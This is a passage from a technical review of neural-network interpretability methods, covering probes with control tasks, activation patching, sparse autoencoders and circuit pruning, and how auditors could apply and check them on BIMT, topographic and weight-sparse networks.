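where $h$ lists the activations, $a$ has one coefficient per neuron and $b$ is a constant. A nonlinear probe replaces this formula with a small network, usually with one hidden layer. For a numerical variable, the usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variable's variance that the probe predicts on new inputs.

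Nobody seems to have published trained probes for BIMT networks. Liu and colleagues plotted neurons against variables and, in one case, fitted a linear map. The advice below therefore comes mostly from other kinds of networks.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe can score well by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this risk with probes that predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing words. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

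| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points of accuracy but lost most of the selectivity. Shrinking its hidden layer restored some selectivity, but dropout, a popular way to regularize probes, did not reliably help.

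Selectivity matters even more when an auditor compares networks. BIMT's modular-addition network represents each of its 59 numbers with the same 32 neurons. By Cover's counting theorem, a linear probe on 32 live neurons could perfectly fit up to 82% of random yes-or-no labellings of those numbers. BIMT's three modules seem to use only about seven of the neurons, two for each circle and three for the bow tie, and a probe on seven could fit only about one labelling in a billion. Raw accuracy would therefore favour an unpenalized network with 32 live neurons, because a probe could memorize labels from it much more easily.

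*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks as unnatural because their labels are random, so "love" is always a noun or always a verb and the best strategy is pure memorization. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe reached 74.48% on a control task and so ranked as the least selective, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. It is therefore safer to use selectivity as one baseline among several than as a threshold that a probe must pass.

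An untrained network is another useful baseline. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two variables through a fixed random transformation and then through a small network. Once the network had about 100 neurons, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly without training. They recommend also running the probe in reverse, predicting the whole layer from the variables. With 1,024 neurons, the reverse $R^2$ was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 after training, and 0.99 after training with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. The ordinary probe's $R^2$ was 1.000 for both trained networks.

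A wiring-length penalty might raise the reverse score in the same way, but nobody has checked. The reverse score can also be low when a layer represents a variable well but along a curve. For BIMT's circles, the auditor should predict the layer's activations from the cosine and sine of each number's angle, because a linear function of the number cannot fit a circle.

### Readable information may go unused

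Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts black shapes. They copied the middle-layer activations at one shape in a two-shape image into a one-shape image containing the same shape. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2, although linear probes at such locations recovered the count poorly. In the last layers, probes at these locations exceeded 90% accuracy, but copying the activations no longer changed the answer.

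Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch within one probe. They used an SAE to break down a truthfulness probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Of the 100 SAE features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's true-or-false answer. On held-out statements, removing features that were in both groups flipped 12.2% of answers, while removing the same number of features aligned only with the probe flipped 8.5%, and removing random ones flipped 1.0%. The paper's headline gap, 27% against 6%, is wider, but it comes from the statements used to rank the features.

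An auditor who gets a good probe score should therefore follow it with a patching experiment. The patch should use real activations copied from another run rather than a learned map, which can introduce the same problem again. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that nonlinear maps used to choose interventions scored almost perfectly throughout a network's training, while the scores of linear maps stayed closer to the network's own performance.

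### Which neurons to give the probe

To compare a probe's results with a wiring diagram, an auditor can train it separately on each neuron, on one module, on the rest of the layer, and on the whole layer. The $R^2$ scores below are invented to show the patterns:

| Pattern | Best single neuron | Module | Rest of layer | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local coding | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
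| Joint coding within the module | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Redundant copies | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Joint coding across modules | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.94 |

Without a probe on the rest of the layer, information encoded only in the module can't be distinguished from information that is also copied elsewhere in the layer. Each set of neurons needs its own control task, because a probe can memorize more easily when it reads more neurons. Comparing the module with random sets of the same number of live neurons also helps.

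The last pattern can also appear when the neuron outside the module contains nothing about $x_1$. Suppose the module's only neuron carries $x_1 - x_2$, a neuron elsewhere carries $x_2$, and the two variables are independent with equal variance. A linear probe for $x_1$ scores 0.5 on the module, 0 on the other neuron and 1 on both together. The probe uses the second neuron only to cancel the $x_2$ term. Patching would show whether the network does the same.

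Auditors can also use sparse probing, which looks for the smallest set of neurons that predicts a variable well. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) applies this method to language models, partly to address the weaknesses of probing single neurons. The permutation network has only nine live embedding neurons, so an auditor could try all 511 possible sets.

Module probes can fail because a module retains too much of its input. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) trained two recurrent subnetworks of 100 neurons that each received one handwritten digit. Together, the subnetworks had to output the first digit if both were odd or both even, and the second otherwise, so each only had to send the other whether its digit was odd. When they retrained a subnetwork's readout to identify a digit, it was very accurate even if the recurrent weights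 were random. They then added a five-neuron bottleneck before the readout, which could carry the digit's identity but little else about the image.

With this bottleneck, the subnetworks began to specialize only when fewer than about 1% of the possible connections between them remained. Networks with a modularity score of 0.35, out of a maximum of 0.5, could still show almost no specialization. These networks had fixed sparsity between modules and no distance penalty, but the result suggests that modules in a BIMT diagram may not be specialized even if only a few lines cross between them. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) instead tries to produce specialization by making groups of neurons compete for inputs.

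### The slope in the regression transformer

In BIMT's in-context regression task, the network receives an example, $x_1$ and $y_1 = wx_1$, and must output $wx$ for a new input $x$, where $w$ is the slope. Earlier work had found that ordinary transformers encode $w$ linearly. In the BIMT version, Liu and colleagues found several neurons in the last block that correlated with $w$, but none that determined it alone. They relied on plots to argue that two pairs of neurons, (8, 9) and (11, 19), each encode $w$ jointly. They did not report a linear probe on the whole layer, so some weighted sum of many neurons may still give $w$ directly.

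The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear because $y_1$ itself correlates strongly with $w$. According to the paper's appendix, $x_1$ ranges from 1 to 3. If $w$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, its correlation with $y_1$ is 0.96, so a linear probe on a neuron that only copied $y_1$ would have an $R^2$ of 0.92. That neuron would fit the published description of being correlated with the slope but unable to determine it.

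If one neuron in a pair encoded $x_1$ and the other $y_1$, a nonlinear probe could compute $w = y_1/x_1$ and score almost perfectly, even if the network had not yet done the division. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns more generally that an unrestricted probe can succeed through its own computation. The auditor should therefore train the same probe directly on $x_1$ and $y_1$ as a baseline.

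A more direct check is to hold $w$ fixed and vary $x_1$. If the pair encodes only the slope, its two activations should stay constant, and over all inputs they should trace a curve. If they change as $x_1$ varies, the pair also encodes something else.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines whether probes were only detecting a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The auditor can adapt this control by shuffling $w$ among examples with nearly the same $y_1$. A probe that reads only $y_1$ would do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, while a probe that reads the slope would do better on the real ones.

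Probing neurons 8 and 9 together, 11 and 19 together, and all four at once would then show whether the layer holds two copies of the slope. Both linear and nonlinear probes are necessary. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a nonlinear probe with a Hewitt and Liang control recovered the answer in five of ten cases where a simpler readout had failed. A linear probe would probably do badly in one case from BIMT. When Liu and colleagues let $x_1$ pass through zero, where the formula $y_1/x_1$ is undefined, the plane of neurons 9 and 23 split into four regions, and $w$ changed abruptly at the boundaries.

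### An intermediate quantity and a group of permutations

The nested formula is BIMT's clearest case of local coding. The network computes

$$y = \sqrt{I}, \qquad I = (x_1-x_2)^2 + (x_3-x_4)^2$$

and neuron 11, the only live neuron in layer A3, correlates strongly with $I$. Correlation alone cannot show that the neuron holds $I$ rather than the finished answer, because on inputs drawn evenly between −1 and 1, $I$ and $\sqrt{I}$ correlate at 0.97. But Liu and colleagues also plotted the network's output against the neuron's activation and found a close match to a square-root curve. This is much better evidence, since it shows that the square root comes after the neuron.

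The permutation network is harder to interpret. Its 24 permutations form the group $S_4$, and each corresponds to a 3 × 3 matrix that rotates or reflects a tetrahedron. The embedding layer has nine live neurons and the matrix has nine entries, so the layer might store a linear transformation of the matrix. Liu and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear map from the matrix entries to the neurons. The best fit left 56% of the embeddings' total squared size unexplained, and 100 random starting points gave the same result.

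The 100 starts add little evidence because the fit is equivalent to ordinary linear regression, which has a single minimum value. The fit allowed a change of coordinates in the matrices, but the linear map can absorb it. Each neuron has 24 values, one per permutation, so nine matrix entries would on average explain 9/24 of a random set of values, leaving 0.625 unexplained. The learned embeddings fit only slightly better than this random baseline, so the match between nine neurons and nine entries is weak evidence that the network uses this representation.

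Liu and colleagues conclude that at least some nonlinearity is involved, and suggest that the network combines several representations to make its embeddings sparser. This combination could explain the poor fit even without nonlinearity. For example, the neuron that separates even from odd permutations is a one-dimensional representation of $S_4$, and a linear fit to the entries of the 3 × 3 matrices cannot explain any of its activity. The group has five basic representations with 1, 1, 4, 9 and 9 matrix entries, for a total of 24, which is enough to express any set of values on the 24 permutations exactly. An auditor can therefore calculate how much of each neuron's activity belongs to each representation without training a probe.

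### Where task-selective neurons sit

Recurrent networks provide the best evidence on whether a wiring cost groups neurons by what they respond to. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) used BIMT to train a recurrent network with 400 hidden neurons arranged in a 20 × 20 grid. The network learned 20 tasks, many with shared steps, modelled on experiments with rodents and primates. The researchers grouped the roughly 100 important neurons by task variance, which measures how much each neuron's activity varies in each task.

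In the BIMT network, neurons in the same group tended to sit together. *Growing Brains* measured the share of neurons with no neighbour from their own group and the average cluster size, then compared both with 10,000 random rearrangements of the important neurons. The BIMT network was clearly more clustered than the rearrangements, while networks with L1 or no penalty looked random. The finding also held for neurons arranged on a line and for a harder set of 84 tasks.

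The random result for L1 is expected, because L1 ignores neuron positions. A more informative comparison would rearrange the neurons of a trained L1 network to shorten its wiring. If the same clusters appeared, BIMT would mainly be affecting the layout. Liu, Khona and colleagues also did not report probes or ablations, so the clusters show where neurons with similar task profiles sit, but not whether each cluster computes something on its own.

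*Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings* (Achterberg et al., 2023) introduces spatially embedded recurrent networks and reports that their functionally similar units also arrange themselves in space, but use an "energetically efficient mixed-selective code". A neuron with mixed selectivity responds to a combination of task variables, such as a goal's location and the available choices. Such a code can coexist with the clusters in *Growing Brains*, since neurons active in the same tasks can still mix several variables within each task.

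Communicability, the other factor in these networks' penalty, may have contributed to the mixed code. The follow-up by Sheeran and colleagues suggests another possible reason. In its networks, every hidden neuron receives the inputs directly and connects to the output, and the penalty covers only the recurrent weights. A neuron can therefore combine a goal with a choice without any long, penalized connection. BIMT also penalizes the input weights in its feedforward networks, which increases the penalty for this kind of mixing.

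### Mixed selectivity without superposition

Mixed selectivity matters because a tidy layout makes it tempting to give each region a single label. A cluster labelled "goal location" may also encode the choices, and ablating it would then damage both. Elhage and colleagues mention the common hypothesis that metabolic costs in the brain push features toward individual neurons. The spatially embedded networks suggest that mixed selectivity can also occur under an energy cost.

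Mixed neurons do not prove superposition. Suppose the two neurons in the rotated layer that Shi and colleagues describe carry $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, where the variables are independent and have equal variance. Each neuron predicts each variable with an $R^2$ of 0.5, so both look mixed, yet a linear probe on the pair recovers both variables exactly. If the layer had only the second neuron, the $R^2$ would still be 0.5 for each variable, but the two features would share one dimension. Entropy-based selectivity scores, which researchers have applied to vision transformers, describe only single-neuron responses, so they cannot by themselves show whether a layer uses superposition.

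Whether a neuron in a spatially embedded network looks selective or mixed also depends on what counts as a feature. In Sheeran and colleagues' task, the network receives a goal in one of four corners, waits, and then picks the closer of two options. Its 100 neurons are more than enough to give each goal and option its own neuron. But a neuron that responds only to one goal paired with one option looks mixed if goals and options are separate features, and perfectly selective if each pair is a feature. An auditor can distinguish these cases by running every combination of goal and options and checking whether the neuron's response is a sum of separate effects or appears only for particular pairs.

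## What audits of topographic and weight-sparse networks found

Researchers have audited two kinds of network related to locality-regularized ones: vision transformers trained with TopoLoss, which makes neighbouring units alike, and weight-sparse language models. Neither training method penalizes connection length, but the audits used the same tools an auditor would use on BIMT. Some of their most striking results weaken under checks that results on BIMT would also have to pass.

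### Three measurements on nine vision transformers

In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) trained a small vision transformer, a model that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. They used ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 training photographs in 100 classes, and trained with penalty strengths of $\alpha = 0$, 0.1 and 1, using three random seeds for each. In every block, the penalty acted on the weights that produce the attention layer's output, whose 384 units were arranged on a 16 × 24 sheet.

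To measure selectivity, they recorded how each neuron's activation was distributed over the 100 classes and computed the entropy $H$ of that distribution. The score is

$$M = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}$$

which is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. They also trained an SAE on the sixth layer of each network and counted its active entries.

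The third measurement was a patching experiment on 20 of the classes. For each class, Ranka and colleagues found the 16 units that its images activated most. They copied these units' activations from the network's run on an image of the class into its run on an image of another class, and measured the absolute change in the logit. The patching ratio is this change divided by the change from patching 16 random units.

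| Measure | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.2% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Neuron selectivity | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Active SAE entries per token | 1,274 | 1,306 | 1,134 |
| Patching ratio | 1.68 | 2.27 | 2.79 |
| Mean distance between the 16 units | 10.60 | 10.53 | 9.95 |

Ranka and colleagues conclude that topographic training concentrates causal influence in local clusters and reduces superposition somewhat, but leaves individual neurons as mixed as before. The finding about individual neurons is the most secure of the three. The share of neurons scoring above 0.5 rose from 0.26% to 0.78%, but in a layer of 384 units that means three neurons instead of one.

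Even so, the score treats the 100 classes as the features. A neuron that responds only to fur would score low because many classes have fur, so the score could miss an improvement in how neurons represent textures or parts.

### Influence without much clustering

The patching ratio does not depend on where the units sit on the sheet, because Ranka and colleagues chose the 16 units by activation. Their evidence for clusters is the average distance between the chosen units, which fell by 6.1% to 9.95 at the strongest penalty. Sixteen random units would be 10.62 apart on average, and units in a compact 4 × 4 block would be 2.14 apart, so the measured distance is only about 8% of the way from random scatter to a compact block.

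At $\alpha = 0.1$, the distance did not differ reliably from the baseline ($p = 0.66$), yet the patching ratio had already risen by 0.59, slightly more than half of its total increase. Something other than proximity must therefore have caused most of that rise.

One possible explanation is the size of the activations. Units chosen because they respond strongly to a class usually have activations that change more between images than those of random units, which may be why the ratio is 1.68 even without a penalty. If TopoLoss makes activations more uneven, the ratio will rise whether or not a circuit has formed. A fairer control would patch random units whose activations change by the same amount.

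Ranka and colleagues also call the clusters "causally sufficient", which is too strong. Sufficiency would require the patched network to predict the class, but they measure only the absolute change in the logit, which counts a decrease as much as an increase. In their single-class results at $\alpha = 1$, patching the chosen units moved the logit by 0.9 to 1.3, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for random units. A shift of 1 multiplies the odds between two classes by about 2.7, which would often be too little to change the predicted class.

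Ranka and colleagues report $p < 0.0001$ from 60 values, one for each combination of class and seed, but these values are not independent because the 20 classes tested in each network share all its weights. When they compared averages by seed, they got $p = 0.082$. If the average difference in that test was also about 1.12, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 2.6. The strong-penalty networks had ratios of 2.53, 2.89 and 2.97, so an increase is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

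The effect did not carry over to a smaller network. In a four-layer transformer with one seed per setting, the ratio was 1.19 without a penalty, 1.42 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1.12 at $\alpha = 1$. The two architectures also differ in width, accuracy and training time, so the reason is unclear.

To test for local circuits directly, an auditor should choose units by position. On the sheet, the auditor would patch every 4 × 4 window and compare the most influential windows with scattered sets of equally active units. In a BIMT network, the auditor would compare a visible module with a scattered set of live neurons with the same total weight.

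### A dictionary with most of its entries active

A more basic problem is that the SAE results don't match the SAE the paper describes. That SAE is a TopK model with 2,048 entries and $k = 32$, so it can have at most 32 active entries at a time, yet the reported counts are all above 1,100. An appendix describes a second SAE with 1,536 entries and an L1 penalty, and its counts are similar, between 1,189 and 1,316. The main results probably came from an SAE of this second kind.

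If so, about 83% of the entries were active on a typical token at baseline and 74% at the strongest penalty. The layer has 384 dimensions, so the SAE used about three active entries per dimension. A dictionary this dense can reconstruct the activations without separating them into features. In the second SAE, the entries' average selectivity was 0.021 to 0.026, about a tenth of the neurons' score, although the two scores come from different sets of images. These entries are no easier to label by class than the neurons.

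The 11% drop therefore shows that the SAE needed fewer entries to rebuild the activations, which is weak evidence of less superposition. The share of entries that almost never activate rose 19-fold, but only from 0.2% to 3.8%, or from about 3 to 58 of the dictionary's 1,536 entries. Ranka and colleagues also give no baseline from a partly frozen SAE.

Accuracy also complicates the comparison, because it accounts for 72% of the variance in the number of active entries across the nine networks. Ranka and colleagues point out that two of the three strong-penalty networks had fewer active entries than their accuracy predicted, by 54 and 37, while the third had 21 more. These three average 23 fewer than predicted, so the other six must average 12 more. Adjusting for accuracy therefore reduces the gap between the two groups from 156 entries to about 35.

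This adjustment could be too severe, because the penalty may have lowered both accuracy and the number of active entries. In their own TopoLoss networks, Deb and colleagues found that effective dimensionality, a measure of how widely activations spread over different directions, fell as the maps became smoother but did not correlate significantly with performance. Ranka and colleagues saw a similar drop, from 167 principal components needed to capture 95% of the variance at baseline to 142 at $\alpha = 1$. Some of the SAE result may therefore be a real effect of topography. Comparing networks matched on accuracy would give a clearer answer.

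### Two different losses under one name

Ranka and colleagues credit TopoLoss to "Khosla et al." and write it as

$$\alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \|w_i - w_j\|^2$$

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring units and $w_i$ contains the incoming weights of unit $i$. But TopoNets is by Deb, Deb and Murty, and their loss is the negative cosine similarity between the sheet of weights and its blurred copy.

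Halving every weight cuts a squared-difference penalty to a quarter but leaves a cosine penalty unchanged, because the pattern of each unit's weights is no more like its neighbour's. *Similar Accuracy but Different Topographies under Cross-Entropy and Contrastive Learning* reports that under strong topographic penalties, training lowered the penalty by shrinking weights rather than aligning them. It also found that stronger penalties made networks from different seeds less alike, which is another reason to want more than three seeds.

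In the experiments by Ranka and colleagues, however, the typical size of the penalized weights rose by 27% in the main network and more than tripled in the small one. This growth is surprising under a squared-difference penalty but expected under a cosine loss, because the gradient of a cosine loss is at right angles to the weights, so each step tends to lengthen them. The code may therefore have used the cosine loss, and the paper may give the wrong formula.

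The penalty's location also differs. Deb and colleagues applied it to a feedforward layer in each block of their vision transformer, while Ranka and colleagues applied it to the attention output. Ranka and colleagues therefore audited a variant of TopoNets rather than the published method.

Most of these results don't predict what an auditor would find in a BIMT network. TopoLoss does not push features to align with single neurons, and it even encourages neighbouring units to carry similar signals. The L1 part of BIMT's wiring-length penalty favours features that align with neurons, so flat selectivity under TopoLoss does not imply flat selectivity under BIMT.

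### Sixteen times fewer connections

Weight-sparse transformers, like BIMT networks, are trained to use few connections. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they learned an on-off mask over nodes to find the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss, and mean-ablated every deleted node. The nodes were individual neurons, attention channels, and places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream (the running sum that carries information between layers).

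The circuits had roughly 16 times fewer connections than those of dense models with equal loss on the training data. They were also necessary, since deleting a circuit's few nodes and leaving everything else intact severely damaged performance.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. A neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and a second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the whole network, few enough that a person could inspect them all. In the circuit that counts nested brackets, six channels have 283 connections, and components that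 Gao and colleagues left out of the diagram have another 1,217.

The bracket circuit provides the best evidence that such diagrams can describe the full network. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text to estimate the nesting depth. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the network misjudge the depth, and that a very long list would dilute the signal. Both attacks worked, and the second also worked on the unpruned network and on dense models of similar ability.

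An auditor could test BIMT networks in the same way. The formula Liu and colleagues wrote out for squaring a number gives 2.72 at $x = 2$ instead of 4. If the formula describes the mechanism, the full network should make the same mistake.

The 16-fold figure counts connections, so sparse weights can make a circuit look smaller even if it has just as many nodes. Two groups of ten nodes can have 100 connections between them in a dense network, but only ten if nine tenths of the weights are zero. Sparse training also zeroed three quarters of the activations at each node location, which can itself help separate features. BIMT has no such constraint on activations.

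A later paper, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, examined single weights. The researchers had a language model write a short explanation of when a given weight matters, then checked that explanation on new data. By this test, 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse transformers were interpretable, compared with 5–9% in two dense ones, so most weights failed the test even in the sparse models.

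### Spare copies and shared nodes

Gao and colleagues found that concepts were often still "smeared" over several nodes that also served other tasks, though less than in dense models. They suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful to the network, or that their models were still too narrow. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights improved its performance and made its circuits smaller, which supports the second explanation. It also agrees with the results Kong and colleagues obtained by splitting neurons.

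A concept that appears on two nodes may also be a harmless duplicate. Suppose one node carries $a + b$ and another carries $a - b$. On a task where $b$ is always zero, both carry $a$, so an auditor could delete one and double the other's outgoing weight without losing anything. The same edit would lose information on inputs where $b$ is not zero. Gao and colleagues warn that rescaling nodes this way can hide superposition.

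They faced this choice in the bracket circuit, where attention in two successive layers writes the nesting depth to the same channel. To see whether the second layer added anything, they replaced its contribution with a straight-line function of the first layer's contribution. They measured the loss over the whole training distribution, not just the bracket task:

| Change to the second layer's contribution | Increase in loss per token |
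|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0.0040 |
| Replaced by a straight-line function of the first | 0.0007 |

The straight line removes about 83% of the damage, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the second layer mostly amplifies the first. Using the full distribution matters because it would expose the $a + b$ problem. The comparison with zero is less convincing, since a straight-line function includes a constant, so some of the recovery may come from restoring the average value. Mean ablation would show how much the dependence on the first layer adds. The remaining 17% could be noise or information that only the second layer provides.

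This test suits BIMT's in-context regression transformer because two pairs of its neurons each encode the slope. An auditor could replace one pair's activations with values predicted from the other pair, then compare the resulting loss with the loss from mean-ablating the replaced pair. The pairs encode the slope nonlinearly, so the function used for prediction should allow curves as well as straight lines.

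### Circuits that pruning can create

A circuit can be small, readable and accurate even if the network doesn't use it. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) showed this with two-layer transformers trained on short stories. Drori first repeated the main comparison from Gao and colleagues, but counted nodes instead of connections. The sparse models had smaller circuits on the two tasks that involved matching pronouns to names. On the third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits.

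Drori then gave the pruning method a nonsense task. After a sentence opening such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The network had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes to reach a similar loss.

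The search can do this because it has so many circuits to choose from. In a network with 10,000 nodes, specifying which 30 to keep takes about 290 bits. Drori used only ten names, so the rule is just ten yes-or-no choices, or 10 bits. The threefold difference in size is reassuring and suggests a useful control. An auditor can prune for several nonsense tasks and measure how much smaller the real task's circuit is.

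This danger grows with the size of the network. A search over the useful neurons of BIMT's crescent classifier covers only 64 combinations, which leaves little room for a spurious result, while the digit classifiers have far more. Searching over individual weights would add combinations in either kind of network.

Drori also compared the surviving nodes before and after pruning. In one pronoun circuit, the original attention head attended specifically to the name. The pruned head had lost the parts that direct its attention, so it averaged over all the words, and the circuit kept only nodes that respond strongly to names. The pruned circuit still gave the right answer, but by a different mechanism. In the punctuation task, one node separated questions from statements after pruning but not before. Deleting nodes had changed the inputs to the remaining nodes, and so changed what their activations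 meant.

The same could happen when an auditor deletes thin weights from a BIMT network. If two changes cancelled each other out, comparing outputs would not reveal it. The auditor should therefore also plot each live neuron's activation before and after deletion, which is easy with so few neurons.

In the last experiment, the prompts contained two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The correct pronoun matches the first name. Drori pruned using only prompts in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed this wrong rule and gave almost no probability to the correct pronoun when both names had the same gender. The full network got such prompts right 81% of the time.

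The failure is partly due to the choice of examples, because the pruning data could not distinguish between the two rules. This makes it more relevant to other audits, since an auditor rarely knows all the rules that fit the data. Running the extraction with many seeds helps, because if the resulting circuits disagree on new inputs, the data did not determine the rule.

### Stricter tests of what the circuit leaves out

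Drori's experiments set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to the mean. Drori chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then need about 100 nodes. A commenter on the post reported that mean ablation generally gave the smaller circuits. Because of this difference in method, the evidence against zero-ablated circuits is stronger than the evidence against the circuits Gao and colleagues published.

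Normalization layers, which divide activations by their overall size, can also make a small circuit look better than it is. In an invented example, 50 nodes each add 1 unit in the direction of the right answer, and unrelated activity at right angles to it has size 500. After normalization, the signal for the right answer is about 0.1. If pruning keeps only two of the 50 nodes and removes all the unrelated activity, the signal entering the layer is only 2, but normalization scales it to 1, ten times its value in the full network.

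Drori addresses this by freezing the normalization: run the full network first, save the numbers it divides by, and reuse them in the pruned network. In the example, this reduces the signal to 0.004, which shows how little the two nodes contribute. Freezing led to much larger circuits in Drori's models. It improved generalization to same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in a smaller one, so it removes one source of error without guaranteeing faithfulness. BIMT's fully connected networks have no normalization layers, so they do not need this correction.

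Cancellation needs a different remedy. Suppose a circuit leaves out three nodes that contribute +3, −4 and +1 to the output. Deleting all three changes nothing, so they seem irrelevant. A commenter who had seen similar problems in parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple components, proposed deleting only some of the excluded nodes at a time. The choice can be random, or an adversary can choose the nodes that raise the loss most:

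| Excluded nodes deleted | Typical change in output |
|---|---|
| All three | 0 |
| Each with probability 1/2 | 2.5 |
| The worst subset | 4 |

If the excluded nodes do not matter, the output should stay the same in every row. Without limits, the adversary could exploit random noise to break a faithful circuit, so the commenter's scheme requires it to choose one set of deletions for a whole batch of inputs instead of a new set for each input.

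Adversarial deletion is especially simple for the thin weights of a BIMT network. For a single neuron and input, the auditor can total the positive and negative contributions from thin weights separately. The larger total, in absolute value, is the most that deleting any subset of these weights could shift the neuron's summed input. Deleting all the thin weights shifts it only by the net of the two totals, which may be close to zero.

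Gao and colleagues discuss a still stricter standard called causal scrubbing. An auditor must be able to replace every supposedly irrelevant node with its value from another input, and exchange any two values that the explanation treats as equivalent, without hurting performance. Their circuits do not fully meet this standard, and in early tests even the first requirement was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test. They defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should usually hurt a circuit's performance, making it look worse rather than better. Drori's nonsense task shows that a search over masks can find exceptions.

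They also identify a weakness in patching between matched inputs. In one task, each pair of programs differed in the type of a variable but used the same variable name. Patching between them leaves the name unchanged, so it cannot detect the part of the circuit that copies the name. Similarly, patching $x_2$ in BIMT's two-formula network while holding $x_4$ fixed does not show which neurons carry $x_4$, so each input needs its own set of patches.

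Drori suggested that attribution graphs, which trace influence between learned features, deserve similar scrutiny. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports one such failure in a toy network with a known computation. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, sometimes replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations, which matched the network's behaviour but not the sequence of steps it used.

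### More modular weights with equally large circuits

The most thorough follow-up, *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026), tested whether removing weights from a trained network simplifies its decisions. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from vision transformers trained on ImageNet, then trained them briefly to recover accuracy. The control was a dense network that received the same extra training.

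Zhang measured modularity by how much more cleanly a network's weights split into groups than shuffled copies of the same weights. This difference rose from 0.27 in the dense network to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed, which would usually be taken to mean that the networks had become much more modular.

Removing weights did not make the networks' circuits smaller or more separate. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a small set of nodes that reproduced the network's own decisions about whether an image belonged to that class. Zhang limited how much normalization could amplify the remaining nodes, and compared circuits that agreed equally well with their full networks. The circuits contained an average of 15.0% of the nodes in a dense network and between 15.6% and 15.9% in four networks with weights removed. Circuits for different classes overlapped at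 least as much in those four networks as in the dense one.

The circuits contained about a third as many weights after 70% removal and a ninth as many after 90%, but only because weights were missing throughout the network. As a share of the surviving weights, the circuits were slightly larger than in the dense network. Comparisons of BIMT circuits by number of retained connections have the same weakness, since they don't account for how sparse the whole network is.

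The extraction method greatly affected the results. On 20 of the classes, one sparse network's circuits were 6.1 percentage points larger than the dense network's when the search was shown all images of the target class first. When the images were shuffled, the difference was 1.5 points. Zhang's confidence intervals reflect variation between classes but not between training runs, a limitation shared with Nainani's BIMT study.

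Zhang checked the circuits with a restoration test, which does not rely on ablating nodes. After removing 70% of the dense network's weights with no further training, Zhang restored only the removed weights in one class's circuit. This reversed 93% of the damage, measured by the log-probability of the correct class and summed over all classes. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or between random nodes reversed at most 42%. An auditor could damage an entire BIMT network, repair one module, and check whether the output that the diagram assigns to that module recovers more than it does after an equally large repair elsewhere.

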